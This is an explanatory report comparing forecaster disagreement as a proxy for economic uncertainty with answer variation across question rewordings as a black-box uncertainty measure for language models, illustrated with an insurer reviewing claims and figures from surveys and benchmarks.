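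People whose growth or inflation forecasts were one percentage point further from the others' had ranges only about 0.11 points wider. Disagreement explained 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty for growth, 0.5% for inflation and 0.1% for unemployment. When Rich and Tracy allowed for differences between forecasters and between surveys, these effects became indistinguishable from zero.

Measuring disagreement by the distance between whole density forecasts gave a stronger link, explaining 5% to 10% of the variation. But part of that link is built into the measure. If two people have the same central forecast but one is much less sure, their distributions differ, so the extra uncertainty counts as disagreement. The measure also requires density forecasts, and anyone who has those can measure uncertainty directly.

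### Does the link hold in calm periods?

Lahiri and Sheng expect disagreement to be a reasonable guide to uncertainty when the economy is stable. Rich and Tracy tested this by comparing 1999–2007, which they treat as calm, with 2010–2017, which they treat as volatile. In both periods, disagreement between point forecasts explained at most 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty, and the estimated effect was slightly negative for inflation and unemployment. They concluded that disagreement does not work as a stand-in for uncertainty, whatever the economic conditions.

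This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Lahiri and Sheng's formula is about panel averages. It doesn't imply that the person furthest from the others is the least sure, since someone with an unusual model may be very confident in it.

Rich and Tracy also show that individual uncertainty and individual disagreement vary in different ways. For each, the table gives the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between forecasters and the share that comes from changes over time that affect the whole panel. The remaining variation is specific to one forecaster in one survey.

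| | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: between forecasters | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| Uncertainty: over time | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Disagreement: between forecasters | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Disagreement: over time | 44% | 29% | 36% |

Some forecasters habitually give wide ranges and others narrow ones, whatever is happening in the economy. Of the quarter of the panel least certain about growth, 75% were in that group again in the next survey. Of the quarter with the most unusual point forecasts, only 33% were, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Disagreement mostly rises and falls for everyone at once, as it did in the financial crisis. Because uncertainty and disagreement vary in such different ways, they can't be closely correlated across individuals.

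Averaging over the panel removes most of these personal habits, so the average series are a fairer test of Lahiri and Sheng's claim. They also count against it, since the negative correlation for inflation before mid-2007 comes from averages in a calm period. This may be because disagreement in calm periods often has little to do with doubt. Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, found that in normal times, differences in long-term beliefs drive disagreement about inflation at long horizons. People may hold such beliefs quite confidently.

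Lahiri and Sheng's other condition was a short forecast horizon, but the blog's correlations and Rich and Tracy's regressions both use forecasts one year ahead. Glas and Hartmann (2016), in *Inflation uncertainty, disagreement and monetary policy*, compared several horizons in the ECB survey and found that the gap between average uncertainty and disagreement grew with the horizon, as the formula predicts. So the European evidence counts against relying on disagreement in calm periods at a one-year horizon, but is less clear about forecasts for the next few months.

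The choice of survey may also matter. A correlation between disagreement and uncertainty is hard to detect when neither changes much, and euro-area inflation was fairly steady before the crisis, whereas the American data that Giordani and Söderlind used include the high inflation of the 1970s. Their correlation of 0.60 comes from first-quarter surveys alone, so the shrinking horizon can't explain it.

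A study of the Bank of England's survey of forecasters by Boero, Smith and Wallis, summarised by Rich and Tracy, supports the same conclusion. They found little support for disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty until they included the financial crisis, when the correlation became strongly positive, mainly because of the first months of the crisis. Boero, Smith and Wallis concluded that large swings in disagreement are informative and small ones are not. This is almost the reverse of Lahiri and Sheng's advice, but it fits Glas's finding that the link was weaker when he looked separately at the periods before and after the Great Recession began. In an earlier paper, *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, Rich and Tracy (2017) object that a stand-in has to work over the whole period for which someone wants to use it. That is a fair objection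 to using disagreement as a continuous measure, but a weaker one to using a large jump as a warning.

### Are density forecasts a sound yardstick?

Nearly all these tests treat density forecasts as accurate measures of how unsure people are. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) checks this using a 2014 change to the American survey. The survey narrowed the ranges for one measure of inflation from one percentage point to half a point, but left the ranges for two other measures unchanged. If people had a fixed distribution in mind, they would have spread it over about twice as many ranges, but the average number they used rose only from four to five. Their measured uncertainty fell by about a third, while uncertainty about the other two measures hardly changed.

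The survey had also changed its ranges in 1981 and 1992. Knüppel and Pavlova estimate that doubling the width of the ranges raises measured uncertainty by nearly half, even if forecasters are no less sure. Disagreement between point forecasts doesn't jump in the same way, so each change weakens the measured link between disagreement and uncertainty. Knüppel and Pavlova name Giordani and Söderlind, Lahiri and Sheng, and Rich and Tracy among those whose American results depend on the widths. Rich and Tracy merged the narrower ranges into wider ones, but that works only if forecasters report the same distribution whatever ranges they see.

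Changing widths can't explain the European results, because the ECB kept its widths fixed over the years Rich and Tracy studied. The European density forecasts have another problem. Vansteenberghe (2024) found that the distance of expected inflation from the ECB's target explains 42% of the variation in their variance, and he regards this as a mechanical effect of the level of inflation. Clements (2025) also notes in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* that people's point and density forecasts do not always match.

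Density forecasts also tend to be too narrow. In Lahiri and Sheng's data, intervals meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did so only about 74% to 89% of the time. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the true spread was almost one and a half times the stated spread at 74% coverage, but only about 3% larger at 89%. Knüppel and Pavlova compared stated uncertainty with actual errors for 1983 to 2024, excluding the most extreme year for each variable. Even after they corrected for the changes in width, stated uncertainty was too small for forecasts made in the first quarter of the target year or earlier.

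This weakens both sides' arguments. Disagreement is usually smaller than stated uncertainty, so if true uncertainty is larger still, disagreement understates it by more than the surveys suggest. But a low correlation with a flawed measure of uncertainty is also weaker evidence against disagreement. If everyone's ranges were too narrow by the same proportion every year, the correlation would not change, so the error in the density forecasts helps defenders of disagreement only if it varies over time.

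Density forecasts do respond to information in at least one sensible way. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024, published 2025), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that forecasters' stated variance falls as the forecast date approaches, as it should if they are learning. The direction in which the variance changes over a forecast's life is thus more trustworthy than its level, or than comparisons across years in which the survey form changed.

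### Using errors as the yardstick

For someone deciding which forecasts to distrust, the size of the eventual error matters more than the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Rich and Tracy used the ECB survey from 1999 to 2014 to test whether disagreement or stated uncertainty better predicted the error of a person's point forecast. For all three variables, people whose forecasts were further from the others' made larger errors, while stated uncertainty had no significant relationship with the error.

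But neither explained much of the variation in accuracy. Most of it came from the date, because some periods were hard for the whole panel. Comparing forecasters can help identify the weaker forecasts in a given survey, but it doesn't help predict whether all of them will be inaccurate.

Knüppel and Pavlova's figures for the American survey show how large that shared part is. Average squared error equals the squared error of the mean forecast plus disagreement, so disagreement's share can be calculated without relying on any forecaster's stated spread. The table gives this share for their averages, leaving out 2022 for inflation and 2020 for growth.

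| When the panel made the forecast | Inflation: disagreement's share | Growth: disagreement's share |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before | 29% | 19% |
| First quarter of the target year | 47% | 36% |
| Fourth quarter of the target year | 70% | 68% |

This supports Lahiri and Sheng's claim about the forecast horizon. Disagreement makes up most of the error in forecasts made near the end of the target year, but much less in forecasts made almost two years earlier.

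However, these are averages over about four decades, so they don't show whether forecasters disagree more before a large error. For inflation in 2022, the difference between the averages with and without that year implies that the mean forecast from early 2021 was wrong by about five percentage points, while disagreement among the forecasters was no higher than usual.

### Disagreement as one ingredient

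A weak stand-in may still improve a forecast of uncertainty when combined with other information. Krueger and Nolte (2016), in *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, used the spread of survey forecasts to predict the whole distribution of possible outcomes for US economic variables, using only the data available at the time. They found that the spread can help, but that a model that extracts too much from it will fit noise in past data. A simple one-parameter model based on changes in the spread over time did well.

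The averages from the American survey can illustrate the general idea, though this is not Krueger and Nolte's model. For inflation forecasts made in the first quarter of the year before, the squared error of the mean forecast averaged 1.06 without 2022, and disagreement averaged 0.44. A simple rule would be

predicted variance = 1.06 + current disagreement

In a typical year this gives 1.50, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If disagreement doubles, the standard deviation rises to about 1.4. Estimating it from disagreement alone would give 0.7 in the typical year and 0.9 after the doubling, which is too low both times and exaggerates the change.

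The rule corrects the level of estimated uncertainty by adding the usual size of the shared error, but it doesn't indicate when that error will be unusually large. Disagreement was ordinary in early 2021, so the rule would have given a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for 2022. The mean forecast missed by about four times that.

In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (2024; published in a journal in 2026), Rich and Tracy found that some participants in the ECB survey consistently forecast better than others, both for a single variable and across variables. An ordinary measure of disagreement gives an unusual forecast the same weight whether it comes from a better or a worse forecaster, so a measure that took past accuracy into account might be more informative.

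## What does variation across rewordings of a question measure?

A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, but many commercial services return only the text. An insurer using one of these services has to estimate the model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary. Rewording the question is one way to make them vary. What that variation measures depends on whether the rewordings ask the same thing and on what else can change an answer.

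### Making and checking the rewordings

The procedure has five steps: generate rewordings of the question, check that they keep its meaning, collect an answer to each, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute a score from the group sizes.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each question while keeping its meaning. Some rewrites followed a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Others had to use a particular tone, such as formal, casual or polite.

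Three filters then removed candidates. The first dropped any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near-copy tests very little. The second used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the rewording and the original were interchangeable. The third used a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. This filter kept a rewording only if it and the original each followed from the other.

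The two-way test catches rewordings that lose a condition. "I am a police officer, my son bit my ankle and I went to hospital" implies "My son bit my ankle and I went to hospital", but the shorter sentence does not imply the longer one. A rewording without the customer's job would omit the fact that determines whether the policy's exclusion applies.

### From answers to a score

In the ankle bite example, a split of three "pays" verdicts to two "does not pay" gave an agreement rate of 0.6. Two other common scores for the same five verdicts are:

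pair-disagreement = 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats

Pair-disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random will differ, when the same verdict can be drawn twice. If each wording is paired only with a different one, six of the ten pairs disagree. Entropy, which Rich and Tracy applied to density forecasts, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.67 nats is close to the maximum of 0.69.

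With "pays" scored as 1 and "does not pay" as 0, the variance of these five verdicts is 0.24. Pair-disagreement is twice the variance, so it is closely related to the economists' measure. For yes-or-no questions, all three scores rank cases in the same order, so the choice between them only changes where the threshold goes.

With more than two possible answers, the scores can rank cases differently. If five answers split 3–1–1, the agreement rate is 0.6, the same as for a 3–2 split, but pair-disagreement rises to 0.56 and entropy to 0.95. A threshold on the agreement rate would therefore not distinguish a question with one serious rival answer from one with scattered answers.

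Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, also distinguish uncertainty, which is a property of the question, from confidence, which applies to a particular answer. In the 3–2 split, the entropy is 0.67 whichever verdict the insurer sends, but the confidence is 0.6 for "pays" and 0.4 for "does not pay". They report that confidence more reliably indicates whether a given response is correct. The distinction matters if the insurer answers the customer's own wording and uses the rewordings only as a check, because the answer it sends may be the minority one.

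### Free text and semantic entropy

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so the program has to group them before it can count them. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (group's share) × ln(group's share)

The original version calculates each group's share from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers. For services that return only text, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the fraction of answers in each group. It puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other, the same two-way test that Faghih and colleagues apply to questions.

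Lin and colleagues give the example "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", with the answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". If we count these as three different strings, their entropy is 1.10 nats. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and a semantic entropy of 0.64 nats.

Grouping answers can introduce errors. "Greece" and "Olympia" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones, so a program that must classify them as one or the other will sometimes count a disagreement that isn't there or miss a real one. Wang and Zhang point out that two answers can look very similar and still conflict on a date or a quantity. A reply that a claim "is covered up to €5,000" resembles one with the figure "€50,000", and grouping them together would hide a tenfold difference in coverage.

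Answers can also vary because the question allows more than one. Lin and colleagues note that in 2023, the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl had two fair answers, 2017 and 2018, because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that alternates between the two may have learned all the facts. A reviewer who gets such a case should ask what the customer meant.

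### Why answer frequencies might match the model's probabilities

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) make an early attempt to explain why rewording works. They consider a model that always gives its most probable answer to a multiple-choice question, and prove their result for two possible answers, A and B.

The model turns the question into a long list of numbers and computes from them a score s, which is positive when A is the more probable answer. The probability of A is

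p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 0.85, the probability of A is 0.70. But the model always gives the more probable answer, so it will answer A every time someone asks in that wording, and its responses won't reveal the 30% probability of the other answer.

A rewording changes the list of numbers a little, which changes the score to s + ε. The model answers A whenever s + ε is above zero. Yang and colleagues assume that ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, centred on zero and with a scale of 1. Under that assumption,

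share of rewordings answered A = P(ε > −s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = p(A)

About 70% of the rewordings will therefore get the answer A. An outsider can count the answers to estimate a probability that the service never disclosed.

The result depends heavily on the scale of the noise. If the rewordings change the question a lot and the scale is 2, the share falls to 1 / (1 + e^(−s/2)), or 0.60. If they change it only a little and the scale is 0.5, the share rises to 0.85. The same model can therefore look fairly confident or only slightly so, depending on how much the rewordings change the question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is generally unknown, but they found that the shape of the noise in their experiments was often close to logistic.

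The derivation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so even if every assumption holds, the method recovers only the model's confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a false belief about what a policy covers. About 95% of rewordings will then produce the false answer, and an insurer who tries five rewordings will get that answer all five times in 77% of cases. How often models are this confident and wrong can't be derived from the theory and has to be measured.

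### The results for Llama-2 and Mistral

Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rewording on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, small open models from 2023. Each model rewrote the questions itself, without seeing the answer options, and then answered ten rewordings of each. The table gives Mistral's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's most common answer was correct.

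| Kind of rewording | What it does | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks the original question once | 74.2% | 0.50 |
| Reword | Replaces words with synonyms | 61.9% | 0.85 |
| Rephrase | Also changes the sentence structure | 55.5% | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | Rebuilds the question | 52.5% | 0.83 |
| Expansion | Adds detail and context | 60.2% | 0.85 |

The AUROC in the first row is 0.50 by construction, because treating a single answer as certain gives every question the same confidence. All four kinds of rewording gave a useful warning signal, but they lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points. The larger Llama-2 model's accuracy fell less on the same test, by about 6 points.

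Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question, and their examples support this. One question was which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the correct answer was saliva in the mouth. Mistral's expanded version included the phrase "enzyme secretion", which points towards the two wrong options that contain the word "enzymes". In the larger Llama-2 model's version, the question became which part has the most significant "logic-based influence" on the breakdown of food, which makes no sense.

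These models are open, so Yang and colleagues could compare the rewordings with the probabilities themselves. The best kind of rewording had a higher AUROC than the probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test, for instance 0.85 against 0.74 for Mistral on ARC-Challenge. This is better than the theory predicts, since a method that only recovered the probabilities would do no better than using them directly. The lost accuracy may explain part of the gap. A garbled rewording can make a model miss a question it would otherwise have got right, and such errors are easy to flag because they come with visible disagreement.

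The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probabilities and the correct answer, also penalises the extra errors. The model's own probabilities had better Brier scores in seven of the nine comparisons, though often narrowly.

Whether rewording worked better than resampling depended on the model. Yang and colleagues also had the models sample each next word from the 40 most likely, so that repeating one wording could produce different answers. For Mistral, adding any kind of rewording to this sampling raised the AUROC on all three tests. On ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.60 to between 0.82 and 0.86. For the larger Llama-2 model, adding rewordings lowered the AUROC in every case.

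A probable reason is that Mistral gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. A model that gives its answer a 99% probability and one that gives it 99.9% will both usually produce ten matching answers when the same question is asked ten times, so telling them apart takes a stronger disturbance, such as rewording. The Llama-2 model gave its answers lower probabilities, so they already varied when someone repeated the question, and rewording may only have added noise.

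### How rewording compares with other methods in 2026

In June 2026 Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, using DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. They used 500 questions for each combination of model and test. They tested all the methods that compare repeated or reworded responses on the same set of answers, so a bad rewording could weaken the warning signal without making the answers worse. The table shows average AUROC on three sets of questions with free-text answers.

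| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model reasons, answers and states its confidence once | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy over five repeats of one wording | 0.761 |
| Average similarity of five repeats of one wording | 0.765 |
| SPUQ: similarity of answers across rewordings | 0.776 |
| SelfCheckGPT: contradictions between the answer and five repeats | 0.783 |
| The model lists several answers with probabilities, averaged over five repeats | 0.825 |

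SPUQ, which used four rewordings, scored higher than semantic entropy in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test. But the two methods also compare answers differently, so the fairer comparison is with the average similarity of repeats, which, like SPUQ, measures how close answers are in meaning on a continuous scale. Rewording scores only about 0.01 higher in that comparison, much less than the 0.06 advantage that Cox and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

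The last row suggests an alternative that needs fewer calls to the model. The model names several candidate answers, including "none of the above", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. Run once, this method had an average AUROC of 0.771, about the same as SPUQ with five calls.

Wang and Zhang found no method that was best everywhere, though methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions. SteerConf ranked answers best overall on the free-text questions. It varies the instructions from cautious to confident, then combines the model's average stated confidence with how consistent that confidence and the answer remain, so disagreement is one part of its score. On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy scored 0.692, compared with 0.858 for a method in which the model first argues for each option and then rates them all.

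### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues studied the variation itself by testing 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, both from 2025. Each model always generated the most probable next word, so that differences between answers would come from the wording and not from random sampling.

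Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, with a third label on the factual questions for declining to answer. A set of rewordings is in conflict if its answers received at least two different labels. The table shows five of the 52 results, in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average wording | Correct, majority label | Sets in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
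| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 47.6 |

Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points and never by more than 7.3, yet up to 47.6% of sets were in conflict, because gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority label, but the two labels differed on 23% of the questions. An insurer that tested its model only on total accuracy would miss these differences. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were steadier.

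The share of sets in conflict is a strict measure, because a single differing answer puts a set in conflict. GSM8K questions had about eight rewordings each on average. A model that answers each wording correctly 97% of the time, independently, would have a conflict in roughly a quarter of its sets of nine (the original and eight rewordings). For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 15.1% of sets were in conflict, but the majority label differed from the label for the original wording on only 3.1%.

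The labels also hide some disagreements and exaggerate others. Two different wrong answers don't conflict, because both count as "incorrect". Qwen3 1.7B had conflicts in 47% of its SimpleQA sets, although it was right only about 1% of the time. Most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and declining to answer, so they reflect the model's willingness to guess more than its knowledge.

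Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably. They argue that a model will almost never guess the right name or number by chance. This is persuasive for open questions with thousands of possible answers, but not for the ankle bite question, which has only two. A model that knew nothing about insurance and guessed on each of five wordings would be right at least once 97% of the time.

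### How much of the variation comes from changed meaning?

If a rewording asks something slightly different, a model may be right to change its answer. Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgements matched the automatic checks for 92.4% of pairs on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

These are high figures for single pairs, but each question has several rewordings. If the rewording changed the meaning in the other 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, and these pairs were spread at random, about half of all GSM8K sets would contain at least one. That could also explain why GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.3 points while the accuracy of its majority label hardly changed. The model may have answered most rewordings correctly and been marked wrong on those whose meaning had changed. Memorising the published questions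 could also make a model do worse on new wordings, but the model would then probably fail on most wordings of a question, which would have lowered the majority figure too.

To test for this, Faghih and colleagues kept only the rewordings that a second, stronger model also accepted, which raised agreement with the human judges on GSM8K to about 97.7%. The overall pattern held, with a substantial gap remaining between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording and the share answered correctly in every wording. When answers are labeled only right or wrong, this gap equals the share of sets with conflicting labels.

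However, the effect varied between models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of questions whose majority label differed from the original label fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty rewordings thus account for little of a weak model's variation but perhaps a third to a half of a strong model's. As models become more consistent, bad rewordings may cause a growing share of the flags for human review, unless the checks on rewordings also improve.

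Rewordings can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) audited 400 rewordings by a small Qwen3 model, two for each of 200 questions. Only 13 contained different numbers from the original, and all 13 expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade". Six stopped mid-sentence. The audit compared numbers, so it would not have detected changes in meaning that kept the numbers the same.

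A bigger problem was that the rewordings lacked variety. For 138 of the 200 questions, the model produced the same rewording twice, so the second answer added no information. For eight of the mathematics questions, the rewording was identical to the original, which guaranteed agreement. Other rewordings included part of the solution. In one question, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the rewording mentioned "the remaining 3". A model that can't do the subtraction would get the reworded question right, and if it also happened to get the original right, the matching answers would hide the weakness.

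### How much is run-to-run noise?

A model can change its answer even when the wording and settings stay the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme saw this in legal questions at temperature zero. One cause is that the computers running a model may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. This can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be noise that would also appear if the original question were repeated.

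Measuring the effect of wording requires a baseline for run-to-run noise. Someone can get one by asking each wording several times with the same settings, and can then split the variation into within-wording and between-wording parts, as Cox and colleagues do. Suppose two answers to the same wording differ 5% of the time, and two answers drawn from the whole pool differ 20% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, these figures are proportional to the variances, so a quarter of the variation is run-to-run noise and three quarters comes from the wording.

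The noise may be smaller when researchers run a model on their own machines. Singh and colleagues report perfect agreement for the eight questions whose rewordings were identical to the original, across three sets of instructions, two models and two software systems. That is a small test, and an insurer that uses a commercial service does not control the computers that run the model.

The source of the variation matters less for the insurer's decision about a single claim. In the model that Yang and colleagues propose, a tiny disturbance changes the answer only when s is close to zero, and rewordings of those questions will also produce different answers, so either kind of change is a sign of a close call. The source matters more when the insurer decides which checks to pay for. If most of the variation is run-to-run noise, repeating the customer's own wording will reveal it without any risk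 of changing the meaning.

When a language model decides whether two answers match or whether an answer is correct, inconsistent grading can make the model being tested look less consistent than it is. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues accepted a label only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risky situations, used a majority vote of three judges and excluded cases without a majority from its main results. Voting reduces the effect of one judge's error, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

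## Which results about forecasters carry over to one model asked many times?

The squared-error identity carries over because it holds for any set of numbers. Suppose an insurer asks two models five times each what it costs to replace a broken window. The true cost is €100. Model A answers 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. Model B answers 119, 120, 120, 120 and 121. The identity splits each model's average squared error into two parts.

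| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 100 | 120 |
| Squared error of the mean answer | 0 | 400 |
| Part due to disagreement | 50 | 0.4 |
| Average squared error | 50 | 400.4 |

Model A's answers are typically off by about €7 and Model B's by €20, yet Model B looks more dependable to anyone who doesn't know the true cost. A rule that sends an estimate to human review when the answers span more than €10 would flag Model A's estimate, even though the average of its answers is exactly right, and accept Model B's.

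Asking more often would help only Model A. If someone asked a model the same question thousands of times, the mean of its answers would settle at some value. The gap between that value and the truth is the shared error of its runs, which statisticians call bias. For independent runs,

expected squared error of the mean of N answers = bias² + variance of a single answer / N

Suppose Model A has a bias of 0 and a variance of 62.5, and Model B has a bias of 20 and a variance of 0.5, as their five answers suggest. Averaging fifty answers instead of five would cut Model A's expected squared error from 12.5 to 1.25, but it would cut Model B's only from 400.1 to 400.01.

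A model fits Lahiri and Sheng's formula better than people do in one respect, because forecasters may imitate each other, while separate runs of a model can't influence each other if the insurer starts a new conversation each time. The insurer can also collect hundreds of answers, compared with the Philadelphia Fed's roughly 30 forecasters. This lets the insurer measure disagreement very precisely, although that measurement still leaves out the bias.

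### A floor under the error rate

Whether a policy pays is a verdict rather than a number, so a different result applies. Suppose an insurer asks a model twice about each of 10,000 claims, and the two verdicts differ on 1,200 of them. Each claim has only one right verdict, so at least one verdict in each differing pair is wrong. At least 1,200 of the 20,000 verdicts are therefore wrong, which is 6%, or half the 12% rate at which the pairs differ.

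The general version is

P(two answers differ) ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2 × error rate

Two answers can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they differ is at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong. This sum counts twice the cases where both are wrong, which can only make it larger. If both answers come from the same procedure, they have the same chance of being wrong, and the sum is twice that chance. The errors don't have to be independent.

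The bound is nearly exact when errors are rare and random. If a model gets every yes-or-no question wrong on 1% of its attempts, independently each time, two answers will differ 1.98% of the time. With several answers to one question, the agreement rate, meaning the share of answers that match the most common one, gives a tighter lower bound. The right answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so the share of wrong answers is at least one minus the agreement rate. When the verdicts on the ankle bite split three to two, at least 40% of them are wrong.

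Disagreement across rephrasings gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the rheumatology test, GPT-6 Sol changed six answers, which implies an error rate of at least 4% (six out of 156), but its error rate was about 23%. Laya never changed its answer, so its minimum was zero, but its error rate was 90%.

Even the floor fails if a question has two fair answers or a rewording changed its meaning.

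### Where the analogy with forecasters weakens

Forecasters on a panel have different information and methods. Rewordings all go to one model, so a falsehood it learned in training can affect every answer. The shared part of the error should therefore be larger for one model than for a panel of people. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 0.95, disagreement reflects only a twentieth of the error variance.

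The model's errors are also easier for a reviewer to correct. Much of the forecasters' shared error comes from events that had not happened yet. In early 2021, for example, no reviewer could have looked up inflation for 2022. But the policy already determines whether the insurer pays for the ankle bite. Errors on such questions come from false beliefs, missing information or faulty reasoning, and a claims specialist can correct them by reading the policy.

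Disagreement is a more natural measure of uncertainty for questions with a few possible answers than for numerical forecasts. Suppose a model treats every inflation rate from 0% to 6% as equally likely. If asked for its best single forecast, it should answer 3% every time, because that number minimises the expected squared error. Its answers would agree perfectly even though it is very uncertain. But if a model gives "pays" a probability of 60% and picks its verdict at random with those odds, it will answer "does not pay" in about four runs out of ten.

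Most of the economists' tests compared averages over time, but a high correlation between averages doesn't prove that a review trigger works on single cases. Suppose a model's answers vary on 10% of emails in an ordinary month and on 20% in a month with a big storm, while the share of wrong majority answers rises from 5% to 10%. Both rates double, but all the wrong majority answers could be on emails where the model gave the same answer every time, and then the trigger would catch none of them.

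Economists could compare disagreement among forecasters with density forecasts, in which each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. A model's nearest equivalents are its stated confidence and its token probabilities, the probabilities it computes for each possible next word or piece of a word. Wang and Zhang had models list possible answers with probabilities, which is closest in form to a density forecast.

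Like density forecasts, token probabilities can be overconfident. Yang and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For Mistral-7B on the school science questions, the gap was 25 percentage points with token probabilities and 13 with agreement across rewordings. Rewording gave the smaller gap in eight of nine combinations of model and test. So token probabilities are not necessarily the better guide when they conflict with disagreement across rewordings.

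### Language models in the forecasters' surveys

Several economists have given language models the same surveys as people, so the spread of answers can be compared directly. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the ECB's survey, from 2013 to 2025, in the roles of 2,368 fictional economists. Within a round, every prompt contained the same ECB press release and economic data, and only the economist's biography changed.

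The table compares the two panels in percentage points. Spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts in a typical round. Error is the average distance between the panel's median forecast and the outcome across the rounds from 2013 to 2023.

| | People: spread | GPT-4o: spread | People: error | GPT-4o: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
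| Growth, current year | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth, long term | 0.300 | 0.018 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.582 | 0.024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the people in most of these comparisons, but the spread of its forecasts was only 4% to 24% as wide. For most variables and horizons, at least half of the fictional economists gave exactly the same number in a typical round.

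GPT-4o's spread also fell by about half or more from current-year to long-term forecasts, even though the long-term ones had larger errors and people disagreed more about them. A trigger based on that spread would have sent reviewers the current-year forecasts and let the less accurate long-term ones through. The spread may have fallen because most of the fictional economists gave a conventional long-run figure, such as the ECB's 2% inflation target.

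Shared weights may not be the only cause of the narrow spread, because the fictional economists also had identical data, unlike the members of a real panel. The biographies seem to have mattered little, since leaving them out made no measurable difference to accuracy.

The evidence from the American survey is less clear. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, biographies based on real panel members, along with current data and the panel's previous median forecasts. They report in an online summary that the simulated panel reproduces the spread of the human one, but their detailed results vary. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the model's standard deviation was 0.57 points larger than the human panel's for consumer price inflation and 0.15 points smaller for unemployment.

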